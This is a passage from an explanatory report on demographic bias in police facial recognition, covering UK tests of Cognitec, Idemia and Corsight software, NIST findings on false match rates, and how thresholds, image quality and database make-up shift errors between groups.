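That is a large loss of leads, but it does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. Suppose the higher threshold still found 92% of the people in the database, as 0.9 did in the laboratory. Only 14% of searches returned anyone at the higher threshold, so at most about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. At least 41% of all searches under the old threshold would then have returned only strangers, and almost all of the lost leads would have been false.

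The police complaint is more persuasive if real images score much lower than the laboratory's. The higher threshold may then have removed many correct candidates, and the laboratory's 92% would be far too optimistic for police work. The two published percentages don't show which explanation is right, because they measure how often a search returned anyone, whether or not it was the right person.

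Scottish figures suggest that correct results are rare. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports a match rate of 2%. If other forces had similar results, most of their searches that returned a potential match did not produce a correct one. But the same article reports the commissioner's warning that many custody photographs are too poor for effective matching, which supports the view that real images score lower than laboratory images.

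The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold police use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test states that at the police's operational setting the software would find a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, TPIR reaches 99% only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.8 the differences in false positives between groups were already significant, and at 0.7 searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a stranger 72% of the time. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the summary says the bias arises therefore seems to include the setting that police use.

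The Home Office told the journalists that it took the findings seriously, that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", and that trained officers review every result. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that version 5.5 is old and that later upgrades have significantly reduced bias. If so, the error rates describe the software police are using but may not accurately describe what Cognitec now sells.

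Nobody outside government and the police had a chance to question the choice of threshold in time to influence it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only about a week before issuing the statement on 5 December 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Elected police and crime commissioners also objected, writing that "policing cannot be left to mark its own homework" in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance*.

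### The replacement

The Home Office chose Idemia's algorithm to replace Cognitec's, partly because of bidders' results in the Home Office's own test environment. On the volunteers' photographs, Idemia's algorithm made no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. With a threshold in that range, a police force would not have to choose between leads and fairness on these photographs.

The differences return outside that range. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports an FPIR of 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men at a threshold of 2,010. At a threshold of 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. Black women had the most errors of both kinds with Idemia's software, whereas Black men had the most misses with Cognitec's. Both tests used the same faces, so this difference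 comes from the software.

In real searches, poorer photographs and a much larger database could narrow the error-free range of thresholds from both ends. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, officials will recommend settings based on the laboratory's results and other evidence. Police can then consider changing the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", so forces that want more leads could again press for a lower threshold.

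The Home Office expected the new algorithm to enter service in 2026. When a member of parliament asked in March for the rollout date, the minister Sarah Jones replied that the Home Secretary had commissioned an inspection of police searches, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The inspectors reported in November that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. This finding suggests that Cognitec's software was still in use during the inspection. The inspectors also found officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which the laboratory's test did not cover.

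### When a live system counts as fair

In its March 2026 test of Corsight Apollo 4, the live system, the laboratory judged the algorithm equitable at thresholds of 55 and above for watchlists of both 18,000 and 1,800 images. At a threshold of 50, it judged the algorithm equitable with 1,800 images but not with 18,000.

The verdicts depend on the laboratory's criteria. In its 2025 reports, a system counts as equitable if performance does not vary between groups, or if the variation is either not statistically significant or inconsequential for the people affected. The 2026 report rewords this as a requirement that any statistically significant variation be inconsequential. For live use, it also adopts a numerical limit from the College of Policing's guideline, under which a variation is of concern if it puts the FPIR of the worst-affected group above 1 in 1,000.

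Black women had the highest FPIR at every threshold where the system raised false alerts. The table shows their FPIR with the full test list of about 180,000 images, that rate divided by ten for a watchlist of 18,000, and the verdicts.

| Threshold | False alerts (volunteers who caused them) | FPIR for Black women, 180,000 images | Same, scaled to 18,000 | Equitable with 18,000? | Equitable with 1,800? |
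|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 (27) | 5.02% | 0.50% | No | Yes |
| 50 | 21 (10) | 2.67% | 0.27% | No | Yes |
| 55 | 7 (3) | 0.83% | 0.08% | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 2 (1) | 0.33% | 0.03% | Yes | Yes |
| 63 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 50, shortening the watchlist changes the result from "not equitable" to "equitable", although the algorithm, the threshold and the faces stay the same. The shorter list reduces everyone's false alerts by the same factor, so the rate for Black women falls below 0.1% but their share of the false alerts does not change. The group averages imply that Black women accounted for about 16 of the 21 false alerts at this threshold, although they made up only 15% of the volunteers.

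A good argument for judging a system by its absolute rate of false alerts is that someone walking past a camera cares more about a 1 in 3,700 chance of a false alert than about how that chance compares with other people's. The argument is weaker when a police force scans millions of faces, because there will be enough false alerts for a community to notice who gets them.

Misses followed a different pattern. At a threshold of 55, the system found 94% of the Black men on the list and 86% of the white men. The Cognitec test had the opposite order, but the differences between groups here were not significant. The day of filming had a larger effect, and more Black volunteers came on the day with the best results, at Piccadilly Circus. Better conditions there may explain some of the apparent advantage for Black men.

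### What "not statistically significant" can mean

The National Physical Laboratory found the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences in false alerts between groups were not statistically significant. A non-significant result can mean that the groups are alike or that the test was too small to tell. Here the test was too small, and the laboratory acknowledges that there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference.

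The three volunteers behind the seven false alerts were a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman caused five of the seven. Those five alerts all come from one face that resembles somebody's custody photograph, so they are not independent evidence about Black women. The laboratory was right to calculate a rate for each volunteer and then compare volunteers, but this leaves very little data for rare errors.

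None of the three was white. If ethnicity made no difference and each of the 401 volunteers was equally likely to be among the three, there would still be about a 20% chance that none was white, because more than half of the volunteers were not white. So three affected volunteers were too few to show a difference at the 5% level, even if the system never gave a false alert for a white person. At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers had false alerts and again none was white. Chance alone would produce that result about once in 250 times, and the laboratory found a significant difference.

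The same difference probably exists at both thresholds. The verdict changed partly because false alerts at 55 were too rare for the difference to be detected. The risk is lower at 55, but the data do not show that the remaining false alerts fall evenly across groups.

The false alert rate for Black women at a threshold of 55 is too uncertain to establish that the system meets the guideline limit of 0.1%. Their scaled rate is 0.08%, with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. Allowing for two standard errors, the true rate could be about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. At 63 there were no false alerts, but only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. If one Black woman in 20 were prone to false alerts at that threshold, a sample of 60 would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

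The Idemia test has the same weakness. At a threshold of 2,212, FPIR was 3.8% for Black women and 0.8% for Black men, but the laboratory found no significant variation. The Home Office's phrase "no statistically significant bias" therefore doesn't rule out large differences between groups. It is also too broad, because the laboratory found significant differences by age, sex and ethnicity at other thresholds.

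Under the laboratory's criteria, a difference of any size passes if it is not statistically significant, so a test with fewer volunteers is easier to pass. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, almost any system would count as equitable. Medical researchers who want to show that two treatments work equally well avoid this problem by deciding in advance how large a difference they could tolerate, then requiring the data to rule out anything larger. By that standard, Corsight's result at a threshold of 55 would be "not yet known".

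Small tests can also exaggerate differences. The laboratory compared many pairs of groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. In the Cognitec test, the difference in misses between white and Black volunteers (p = 0.033) might not remain significant after such an adjustment, though the differences in false positives at p < 0.001 probably would.

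### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The Home Office says the Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable custody photographs, roughly 105 times as many as the laboratory used in its test. (POST gives a lower figure of 16.5 million facial records.) The laboratory did not scale its Cognitec results up to the size of the real database, although it did scale its Corsight results down to shorter watchlists.

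If Cognitec's software follows the binomial formula, a search of 19 million images is equivalent to about 105 independent searches of 180,000 images, and it returns no stranger only if none of those smaller searches would. An FPIR of 0.2% at 180,000 images therefore rises to 1 − 0.998^105, or about 19%, at 19 million.

| Threshold | FPIR measured with 180,000 images | FPIR with 19 million images, if the formula holds |
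|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | almost 100% |

On this calculation, almost one in five searches for someone who isn't in the database would return a stranger at a threshold of 0.85, even though that threshold appears to produce almost no false positives in the laboratory. With 16.5 million images the figure would be 17%, so the disagreement over the size of the database makes little difference to the result.

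The laboratory found no false positives at a threshold of 0.9, but even that result is uncertain at this scale. A true FPIR of 0.05% would produce about two false positives in 3,914 searches on average, and none about one time in seven. For 19 million images, the formula scales that 0.05% to 5%.

These figures assume that the software follows the formula, which it may not. NIST's 2019 study did not name Cognitec among the developers whose algorithms keep FPIR almost flat, but that is only weak evidence that a particular version follows the formula. Repeated photographs of the same person also make the formula's answer too high. The real database does not have equal numbers from the six groups, as the test did, so the rates for each group would not all grow by the same factor.

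We can roughly check the formula against the police documents. If the operational threshold is about 0.8 or lower, as the Home Office's claim of over 99% implies, the formula predicts that at least 94% of searches for people who are not in the database return a stranger. Searches for people who are in it should nearly always return someone too. Yet before the council raised the threshold, only 56% of all searches returned a potential match.

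The simple calculation therefore seems to give too high a figure, and at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. Blurred images may lower the scores, the real mix of faces may produce fewer false positives, or the software may partly correct for database size. If blur is responsible, the software is also missing many people who are in the database, and the Home Office's figure of over 99% does not apply to ordinary police searches. If the software corrects for size, the laboratory's false positive rates may be close to the real ones. Researchers could help separate these explanations by searching the full database for volunteers known to be absent from it, first with clear photographs and then with security camera stills.

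## Error differences between demographic groups in one-to-one and one-to-many tests

The National Physical Laboratory had only 401 volunteers, too few to measure rare errors in small groups. For a study published in 2019, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people and compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. A few researchers had already looked for such differences in one-to-one comparison, but according to NIST nobody had done so for one-to-many search.

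The photographs came from four US government collections. The police, immigration application and visa photographs are mostly well-lit portraits. The fourth collection, of travellers entering the country, has poorer photographs because border staff have little time and cannot control the surroundings. Only the police photographs came with a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for ethnicity.

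False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. NIST calls both kinds of gap demographic differentials.

A larger ratio between two groups' error rates does not always mean that more people are affected. If one group has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million and another 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 100, yet hardly anyone at a passport gate will notice. If the gate rejects 5% of one group's rightful travellers and 10% of another's, the ratio is only 2, but an extra 1 in 20 of the second group's travellers has to queue for an officer. The study found false non-match rates on that scale, ranging from below 0.5% to above 10% depending on the algorithm.

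### Who had the most errors in one-to-one comparisons

The group with the most errors depended on the type of error and on the photographs.

| Photographs | Most false matches | Most false non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration applications (good quality) | People born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; fewest for Eastern Europe | Too few errors to compare groups well |
| US police photographs (good quality) | American Indians, with raised rates for Black and Asian people | Asian people and American Indians; fewest for Black people |
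| Border crossings (poorer quality) | The researchers used these photographs to measure misses | People born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people |

With the application photographs, the highest false match rate for any country was about 100 times the lowest. For most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Children and elderly people had more false matches than middle-aged adults, and the youngest children and oldest adults had the most.

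False match rates depend on which strangers the tester compares. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race gave a false match rate about 100 times higher than pairing them at random. A vendor who quotes the rate for random pairs therefore understates the risk from a real impostor, who would choose the passport of someone similar.

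Black people had the fewest misses with the police photographs, whereas people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the most with the border photographs. Grother and colleagues relate this reversal to image quality. American police take their pictures with equipment set up to work well for all races, and border cameras don't meet that standard. The comparison is imperfect because African Americans and travellers born in Africa are different populations. The researchers also warn that the low rate for Black people in the police photographs might have nothing to do with race, because less time may have passed between their two photographs, so their faces would have aged less.

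The ranking of groups by false match rate also varied with the developer's country. Some algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Algorithms from the United States had similarly high rates for Asian people, Black people and Native Americans, according to NIST. The claim that face recognition confuses East Asian faces is therefore true of many products but not all.

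### Searching balanced databases of police photographs

For the search tests, Grother and colleagues used only police photographs of people aged 20 to 40. They built three databases, each with two groups of equal size:

- 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women
- 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women
- 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men

The database held equal numbers of people from each group, which kept one group from having more false positives merely because the database held more faces like theirs. For the mated searches, which look for people who are in the database, the researchers used a photograph from a later calendar year than the one in the database, but no more than five years later. They also searched for equal numbers of people from each group who were not in the database.

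With many algorithms, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men at the same threshold. No database in the experiment contained both Black and white women, and none was built to test Asian people or American Indians, although American Indians had the highest FMR in one-to-one comparisons of police photographs. The finding that Black women had high false positive rates in search is therefore well supported, but the experiment cannot show whether their rates were the highest of any group.

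Searches usually missed Black men less often than white men, by a factor well below two, and missed women more often than men. But when the search had no threshold, the right person was more likely to be near the top of the candidate list for white women than for white men. This was less true of Black women. Grother and colleagues suggest that strangers with very high scores may have pushed the right Black woman out of first place.

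If they are right, a tendency toward false matches also causes misses. Their argument that differences in false positives don't matter in a search without a threshold then needs qualifying, because the high scores that would have produced false positives can still move the right person down the list.

### How differences carry over from comparison to search

Grother and colleagues conclude that differences between groups in one-to-one comparison usually reappear in search. This is because most algorithms search by making many one-to-one comparisons. With these algorithms, a group with a higher FMR also has a higher FPIR, provided that the database contains enough people who resemble the group's members.

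The ratio between the groups can shrink even when the algorithm treats both exactly as before. Suppose one group has an FMR of 1 in 10 million and another 1 in 100,000, and each search makes the same number of comparisons with similar people. The binomial formula gives:

| Comparisons per search | FPIR, first group | FPIR, second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | about 10 |

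FPIR cannot exceed 100%, so the gap looks ten times smaller in the larger database even though both groups are much worse off. The gap also shrank in the British test of Cognitec's software when the laboratory lowered the threshold. A ratio between groups is hard to interpret without each group's error rate.

The exceptions come from some of the developers whose algorithms keep FPIR steady as the database grows. Grother and colleagues found that an Idemia algorithm submitted in June 2018 had very similar FPIRs at fixed thresholds for Black and white men, for Black men and women, and for white men and women. A company's one-to-one results can therefore overstate the demographic differences in its search product.

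Equalizing false positive rates may increase misses for some groups. If a model gives Black men higher similarity scores in all comparisons, they will have more false positives and fewer misses at a fixed threshold. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology had reported this combination for African Americans in one-to-one tests before the NIST study. An algorithm that lowers their scores to equalize false positives should also lose some correct matches. The 2019 results loosely fit this. Grother and colleagues list seven developers among the exceptions to the rule that searches miss Black men less often than white men, and three of them (Aware, Idemia and Tevian) also had steady false positive rates across groups.

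A good result for one version of an algorithm does not guarantee a good result for the next. The newer Idemia algorithm in the British test had clearly unequal false positives between demographic groups at a lenient threshold.

### NIST's current figures

NIST still tests new algorithms, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its results page for one-to-one comparison, has summary tables last updated in March 2025. The tables divide people into 50 groups: five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. Every false match in them involves two good portraits of people from the same group. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000, and then calculates

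worst-to-best ratio = highest FMR of any group ÷ lowest FMR of any group

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the institute's search results, reports that the algorithm Innovatrics 011 had an FMR of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. The ratio of the first rate to the last is about 220, whereas equal rates would give a ratio of 1. All three rates are higher than the overall rate of 1 in 33,000, so a buyer who knew only that figure would expect too few false matches even among young Polish men.

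Region of birth explains only part of this gap. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results from the same algorithm for men aged 20 to 35 only. The rates marked on the chart range from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 by region, a ratio of about 15. Differences in sex and age account for the rest of the gap. A test that compared only young men from different regions would miss the people with the highest rates.

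The worst-to-best ratio depends heavily on the group with the lowest FMR. If that rate is near 1 in a million, even a large test produces very few false matches for the group, and a handful more or fewer can double or halve the ratio. NIST therefore also divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. For three groups with FMRs of 1, 10 and 100 per million, the worst-to-best ratio is 100. The geometric mean is 10 per million, so the second measure is 10, and an error in the best group's rate changes it less. The international standard for measuring demographic differences, published in 2024, requires the second measure and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

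For search, NIST now uses a database of about 728,000 border photographs of 350,000 adults instead of the balanced police databases. It searches this database with 858,000 good-quality application photographs. The test covers women and men from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST sets each threshold so that FPIR is 0.2% for East European women, then measures the other groups at that threshold.

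With one algorithm in NIST's examples, about 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a stranger, an FPIR about 200 times that for East European women. With another algorithm, no group's FPIR exceeded about 0.6%, three times that for East European women. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which holds more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women. Dividing each group's FPIR by the number of people from that group in the database, as NIST does to estimate the underlying FMR, leaves a gap of about 60-fold. Both algorithms searched the same database, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

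IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced in August that it ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest search tests, including a search of 12 million police photographs, and in the "top tier" for fairness in FPIR. The company also reported more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 algorithm in a test with visa and border photographs. High accuracy and small differences between groups can evidently occur together, as they did for some developers in 2019. However, a place in the top tier shows how an algorithm compares with its competitors, so a buyer would still need the rates for each group.

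NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate and better than before with poor images, but finds that their error rates generally still differ between demographic groups. False positives remain more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019, and the choice of algorithm matters as much as ever.

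### When search changes the order of the groups

In the NIST tests, differences between groups mostly kept their direction when the task changed from comparison to search. An older paper from 2023, *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, found that the order of the groups could change. Bhatta, Pangelinan, King and colleagues tested three open-source models on MORPH, a collection of police photographs widely used in research, with about 127,000 images of 26,400 Black and white men and women. The search had no threshold and returned only the most similar face.

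To compare groups, the study used a measure called d′ (d-prime). It takes the difference between the average score for the right person and the average score for a wrong person, and divides it by the typical spread of the two sets of scores:

d′ = |μ_right − μ_wrong| ÷ √((σ_right² + σ_wrong²) ÷ 2)

μ is an average and σ is a standard deviation. In a search, the wrong score is the score of the most similar stranger. A higher d′ means right and wrong scores overlap less, so errors should be rarer. The table gives the results for the ArcFace model.

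| Group | Rank by FMR at one threshold (1 = fewest false matches) | d′, one-to-one | d′, search | d′, search with groups of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1 | 9.21 | 8.50 | 8.43 |
| Black men | 2 | 9.94 | 9.98 | 9.55 |
| White women | 3 | 8.35 | 7.28 | 6.84 |
| Black women | 4 | 8.40 | 6.93 | 6.82 |

Black men had more false matches than white men in verification, yet in search they had the best separation of any group between the right person's scores and strangers' scores. Bhatta and colleagues explain that a false match in verification occurs when a stranger's score passes a fixed threshold, and strangers scored higher against Black men than against white men. In a ranking, the stranger has to score higher than the right person. Black men also scored higher against their own photographs, which more than offset the higher scores from strangers.

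This would not help an innocent Black man who walks past a watchlist camera. He isn't on the list, so it has no high-scoring photograph of him to outrank the photographs of strangers, and the system reports any match that scores above a threshold. The groups' error rates should then fall in the same order as in verification. Two kinds of search with the same model can therefore favour different groups.

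The study also reports that the ranking of Black and white women reversed between comparison and search, but the evidence is weak. Their one-to-one values differ by only 0.05. With groups of equal size, their search values differ by 0.02, and with the AdaFace model Black women were ahead by 0.01. The advantage of Black men over white men is larger, although it almost disappeared for ArcFace when the study compared only the highest wrong scores with the lowest right ones. The difference between women and men was much larger than the difference between Black and white people of the same sex.

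### What blur and low resolution did

Bhatta and colleagues then degraded the search images but left the database photographs clear, as when police search for a face from a security camera. They call their error rate FPIR, but it differs from the FPIR discussed so far. Every person searched for was in the database, and they counted an error when a stranger ranked first. The increase in "FPIR" with blur is therefore an increase in ranking errors in mated searches, and does not measure how often a watchlist camera would stop an unlisted passer-by.

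At the strongest of five levels of blur, ArcFace ranked a stranger first in more than 1% of searches for both Black and white women. Shrinking the images from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28 raised the rate for women above 10%. Men of both races had fewer errors. Scores for strangers hardly changed, but scores for the right person fell until strangers scored higher. AdaFace and MagFace showed the same pattern, although their developers had designed the training to account for image quality.

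The researchers also made the task easier than real police work. They aligned the faces beforehand and told the software that each image contained one. With real footage, the software may fail to find the face at all.

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), a more recent experiment, agrees with the earlier results on misses and adds a result on false positives. It used computer-generated faces degraded in several ways. Misses were generally more common for Asian and Black women, and the gaps widened as the images got worse, especially with turned heads and low resolution. False positives were often most common for Black women and least common for white men, but those gaps narrowed as the images got worse. This would be expected if poor images lower everyone's scores, since fewer strangers and fewer correct matches would reach the threshold.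 A police force that tested its software on worse and worse images could see the gap in false positives close while the gap in misses widened. It is uncertain whether generated faces behave like real ones in this respect.

### Causes, known and suspected

The causes of misses are better understood than those of false matches. A miss happens when two pictures of one person look different to the model, which a bad photograph can easily cause. NIST gives two ways that cameras can photograph some groups worse than others. Poor exposure can lose detail in dark or very fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Grother and colleagues suspected that height mattered at the border, where ceiling lights behind a tall traveller might also leave the face too dark, but they had not tested this.

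Better photographs reduce these misses and the differences between groups. Grother lists very poor images, long gaps between photographs, childhood and injury among the reasons leading algorithms still miss people.

False matches can occur even with good photographs, because a model can score two different people as similar. Critics say that NIST's test images are too good to reflect real use. NIST accepts that it does not have every kind of poor image, but replies that false match rates differ greatly between demographic groups even in well-controlled portraits. This is convincing evidence that the problem exists, but good photographs cannot show how large the differences will be on a street camera.

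Poor photographs can also sometimes raise false matches. Grother showed an example in which a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels received a high score when compared with a larger image of a different person. Turning the head also increased both false matches and misses. He advised keeping such abnormal images away from the neural network. NIST says that poor image quality may widen or narrow the differences in false matches between groups, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody fully understands when each happens.

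The leading explanation for differences in false matches is training data. A network learns to tell apart the people in its training data. If few of them come from one group, it learns little about the features that distinguish members of that group, and it gives pairs of strangers from the group similarity scores that are too high. Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for East Asian faces, which fits this explanation well. However, Grother and colleagues did not examine the training data. They used the developer's location as a rough guide to it, and they said they had not studied causes.

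NIST is more definite in its 2025 guide, which attributes the differences to a lack of diverse training data and to developers not training their models to equalize false positives. The second cause matters because more varied data may not be enough. Bhatta and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which training on equal numbers of photographs from each group did not produce equal accuracy. These studies make it risky to assume that a balanced training set will solve the problem, but training data could still be a cause, since equal numbers of photographs need not be equally varied or equally hard to tell apart.

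Other causes probably apply to particular groups. Studies that Bhatta and colleagues cite link part of the gap between women and men to hairstyles, makeup and face shape. For children, Grother quotes Apple's explanation for its phone unlocking system that distinctive features may not have fully developed before the age of 13. Twins raise false positives in any large database, but they cannot explain the pattern between regions. By Grother's figures, twins make up about 1.2% of people in East Asia and 3.1% in the United States, yet East Asian faces are among those with the most false matches.

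Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same network several times, changing only the mix of faces or the penalty for unequal errors. They could then measure each version's errors at a fixed threshold in both one-to-one and one-to-many tests. Tests of finished commercial algorithms cannot separate the explanations, because each developer changes the data, the network and the training method together.

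## How the make-up of the database and of the searches moves errors between groups

A model can have the same false match rate (FMR) for two groups and still produce far more false positives for one of them in a search. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and of similar age and origin. A person who isn't in the database is therefore more likely to be falsely matched when it holds more people of their sex and of similar age and origin.

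### Who resembles whom

Howard, Sirotin and Vemury, who test biometric systems for the US Department of Homeland Security, reported this pattern in one commercial algorithm in 2019. In 2020, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues tested five commercial algorithms on 333 volunteers (*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*). False matches come from very high scores between strangers, so for each volunteer they found the score that only 1% of comparisons with strangers exceeded. They did this separately for strangers who shared the volunteer's sex and race, only one of the two, or neither. For all five algorithms, this score was higher for strangers who shared both.

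An iris recognition algorithm, which the researchers ran as a control, showed no such effect. People inherit much of the shape of their faces, so those with common ancestry tend to look alike. But iris texture forms largely by chance during development and differs even between one person's two eyes.

Vemury, Howard and Sirotin (2022) report in *Feature Vector Clustering* that 80% of face recognition false positives were between people of the same race and sex. In a test with two sexes and two racial groups, all of equal size, only a quarter of random pairs would share both. A figure of 80% would then mean that a pair of the same race and sex was about 12 times as likely to produce a false match as any other pair. They add that NIST found the same effect in all 138 algorithms it examined.

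NIST gives a similar estimate from its newer search tests, in which false positives were perhaps 10 to 100 times rarer between two groups than within one. But NIST chose regions of birth that are far apart, which makes the groups look more separate than they often are. With the Innovatrics 011 algorithm, about 1 in 1,550 comparisons between two young men born in Ghana gave a false match. For one man born in Ghana and one born in Haiti, the rate was about 1 in 4,600, only three times lower. For Ghana and Poland, it was about 1 in a million or less. NIST also found considerable false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20, so a difference in sex can be weak protection against false matches.

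### A group's error rate in a search

To predict a group's false positive identification rate (FPIR), the tester needs an FMR for every pair of groups. NIST extends the single-group formula as follows:

FPIR_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j)

Here FMR_ij is the false match rate between people from groups i and j, n_j is the number of images of group j in the database, and ∏ means that the terms for all the groups are multiplied together. When the rates are small, the formula becomes a sum:

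FPIR_i ≈ FMR_i1 × n_1 + FMR_i2 × n_2 + …

The expected number of false positives for group i is then p_i × FPIR_i, where p_i is the number of searches for people from the group who are not in the database.

Suppose a database holds one image each of 100,000 people from two groups, A and B. The FMR is 1 in 10 million within either group and 1 in 100 million between them. If each group has 50,000 people in the database, the FPIR for group A is

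50,000 ÷ 10,000,000 + 50,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.5% + 0.05% = 0.55%

and the FPIR for group B is the same. If 90,000 of the people are from A and 10,000 from B, the rates become 0.91% for A and 0.19% for B. A verification test would find no difference between the groups, yet in this database an absent member of A is almost five times as likely as an absent member of B to produce a false positive.

The next table adds search volumes, for 100,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

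| Database (A/B) | Searches (A/B) | False positives, A | False positives, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 275 | 275 | 550 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 455 | 95 | 550 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 819 | 19 | 838 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 91 | 171 | 262 |

When searches are evenly divided between the groups, changing the database moves false positives from B to A and leaves the total unchanged. If most of the searches are also for members of A, the total rises by half, and A has 43 times as many false positives as B. NIST warns that search magnifies a difference between groups when the affected group is present both in the database and among the people searched for. The number of searches does not change the risk in each search, which stays at 0.91% for a member of A in every row with a 90/10 database.

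The make-up of the database would not matter if the FMR were the same for every pair of people, whatever their groups. According to NIST, this is widely thought to be true of fingerprints and irises.

A smaller group in a face database can have a higher FPIR than the largest group. In an invented example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. Searches for people who are not in the database then have an FPIR of about 18% for women and 0.8% for men. Because the FMR is 100 times as high for women, men would have the higher FPIR only if they outnumbered women by more than 100 to 1.

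Like the single-group formula, these calculations fail for algorithms that adjust scores according to who else is in the database.

### The watchlist imbalance effect

Drozdowski and colleagues call the influence of the database's make-up the "watchlist imbalance effect". They compared the formula with real searches, using the ArcFace model and pictures of about 13,000 people from the MORPH collection of police photographs. To limit other causes of error, they chose pictures that roughly met passport standards and removed twins, duplicates and mislabelled images.

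In verification, women had almost four times as many false matches as men, and false matches between a woman and a man were about a tenth as common as those between two people of the same sex. The researchers then varied the share of each sex in the database. The calculated ratios below use NIST's formula with rounded rates of 4 for two women, 1 for two men and 0.1 for a woman and a man.

| Database | Women's FPIR ÷ men's FPIR, calculated | Result of the searches |
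|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 19 | Women far higher |
| Half women, half men | 3.7 | Women higher |
| 75% men | 1.4 | Almost equal |
| 90% men | 0.5 | Men higher |

An operator who had read only the verification results would have expected women to be worse off every time.

The researchers' version of the formula somewhat overestimated the rates but predicted the ratios between women and men very closely. The overestimate probably comes from lookalikes, which also make the single-group formula too high. If lookalikes inflate both groups' predicted rates by a similar proportion, the ratio hardly changes. An operator who knows the FMR for each pair of groups could therefore predict which group a particular database puts at most risk more confidently than how often errors will occur. The experiment tested one model on good photographs and compared groups only by sex, so the predictions may be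 less accurate for blurred images or for groups that overlap more.

Real databases can be very unbalanced. Black men can make up most of the faces in American police databases, according to a report by privacy researchers at Georgetown University that Howard and colleagues cite. In a search of such a database, an innocent Black man would tend to get a higher top score than a white woman, even if the model had equal FMRs for both groups.

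A published FPIR for a demographic group therefore depends on the test database. NIST says its own figures do not generalize to the many other databases in use. The same is true of the figures from the British tests. Black women made up a sixth of the custody photographs in those tests, and their FPIR of 9.9% with Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.8 should be lower in a police database of the same size with fewer Black women.

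### Who the police search for

In an investigative search, a false positive puts the wrong person from the database on the candidate list. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted how many of these people came from each demographic group. It took the top candidate from each non-mated search with Cognitec's software and calculated how the mix of groups among these candidates would change if police searched for each group in different proportions. One calculation divided the searches evenly between six groups. Another followed British arrest figures, as a hypothetical guide to whom police search for.

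The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.7. The shares of searches in the fourth column come from the arrest counts that the laboratory lists.

| Group | Share of searches, even split | Share of top candidates | Share of searches, following arrests | Share of top candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 17% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 17% | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 17% | 37% | 1% | 9% |
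| Black men | 17% | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 17% | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 17% | 4% | 69% | 29% |

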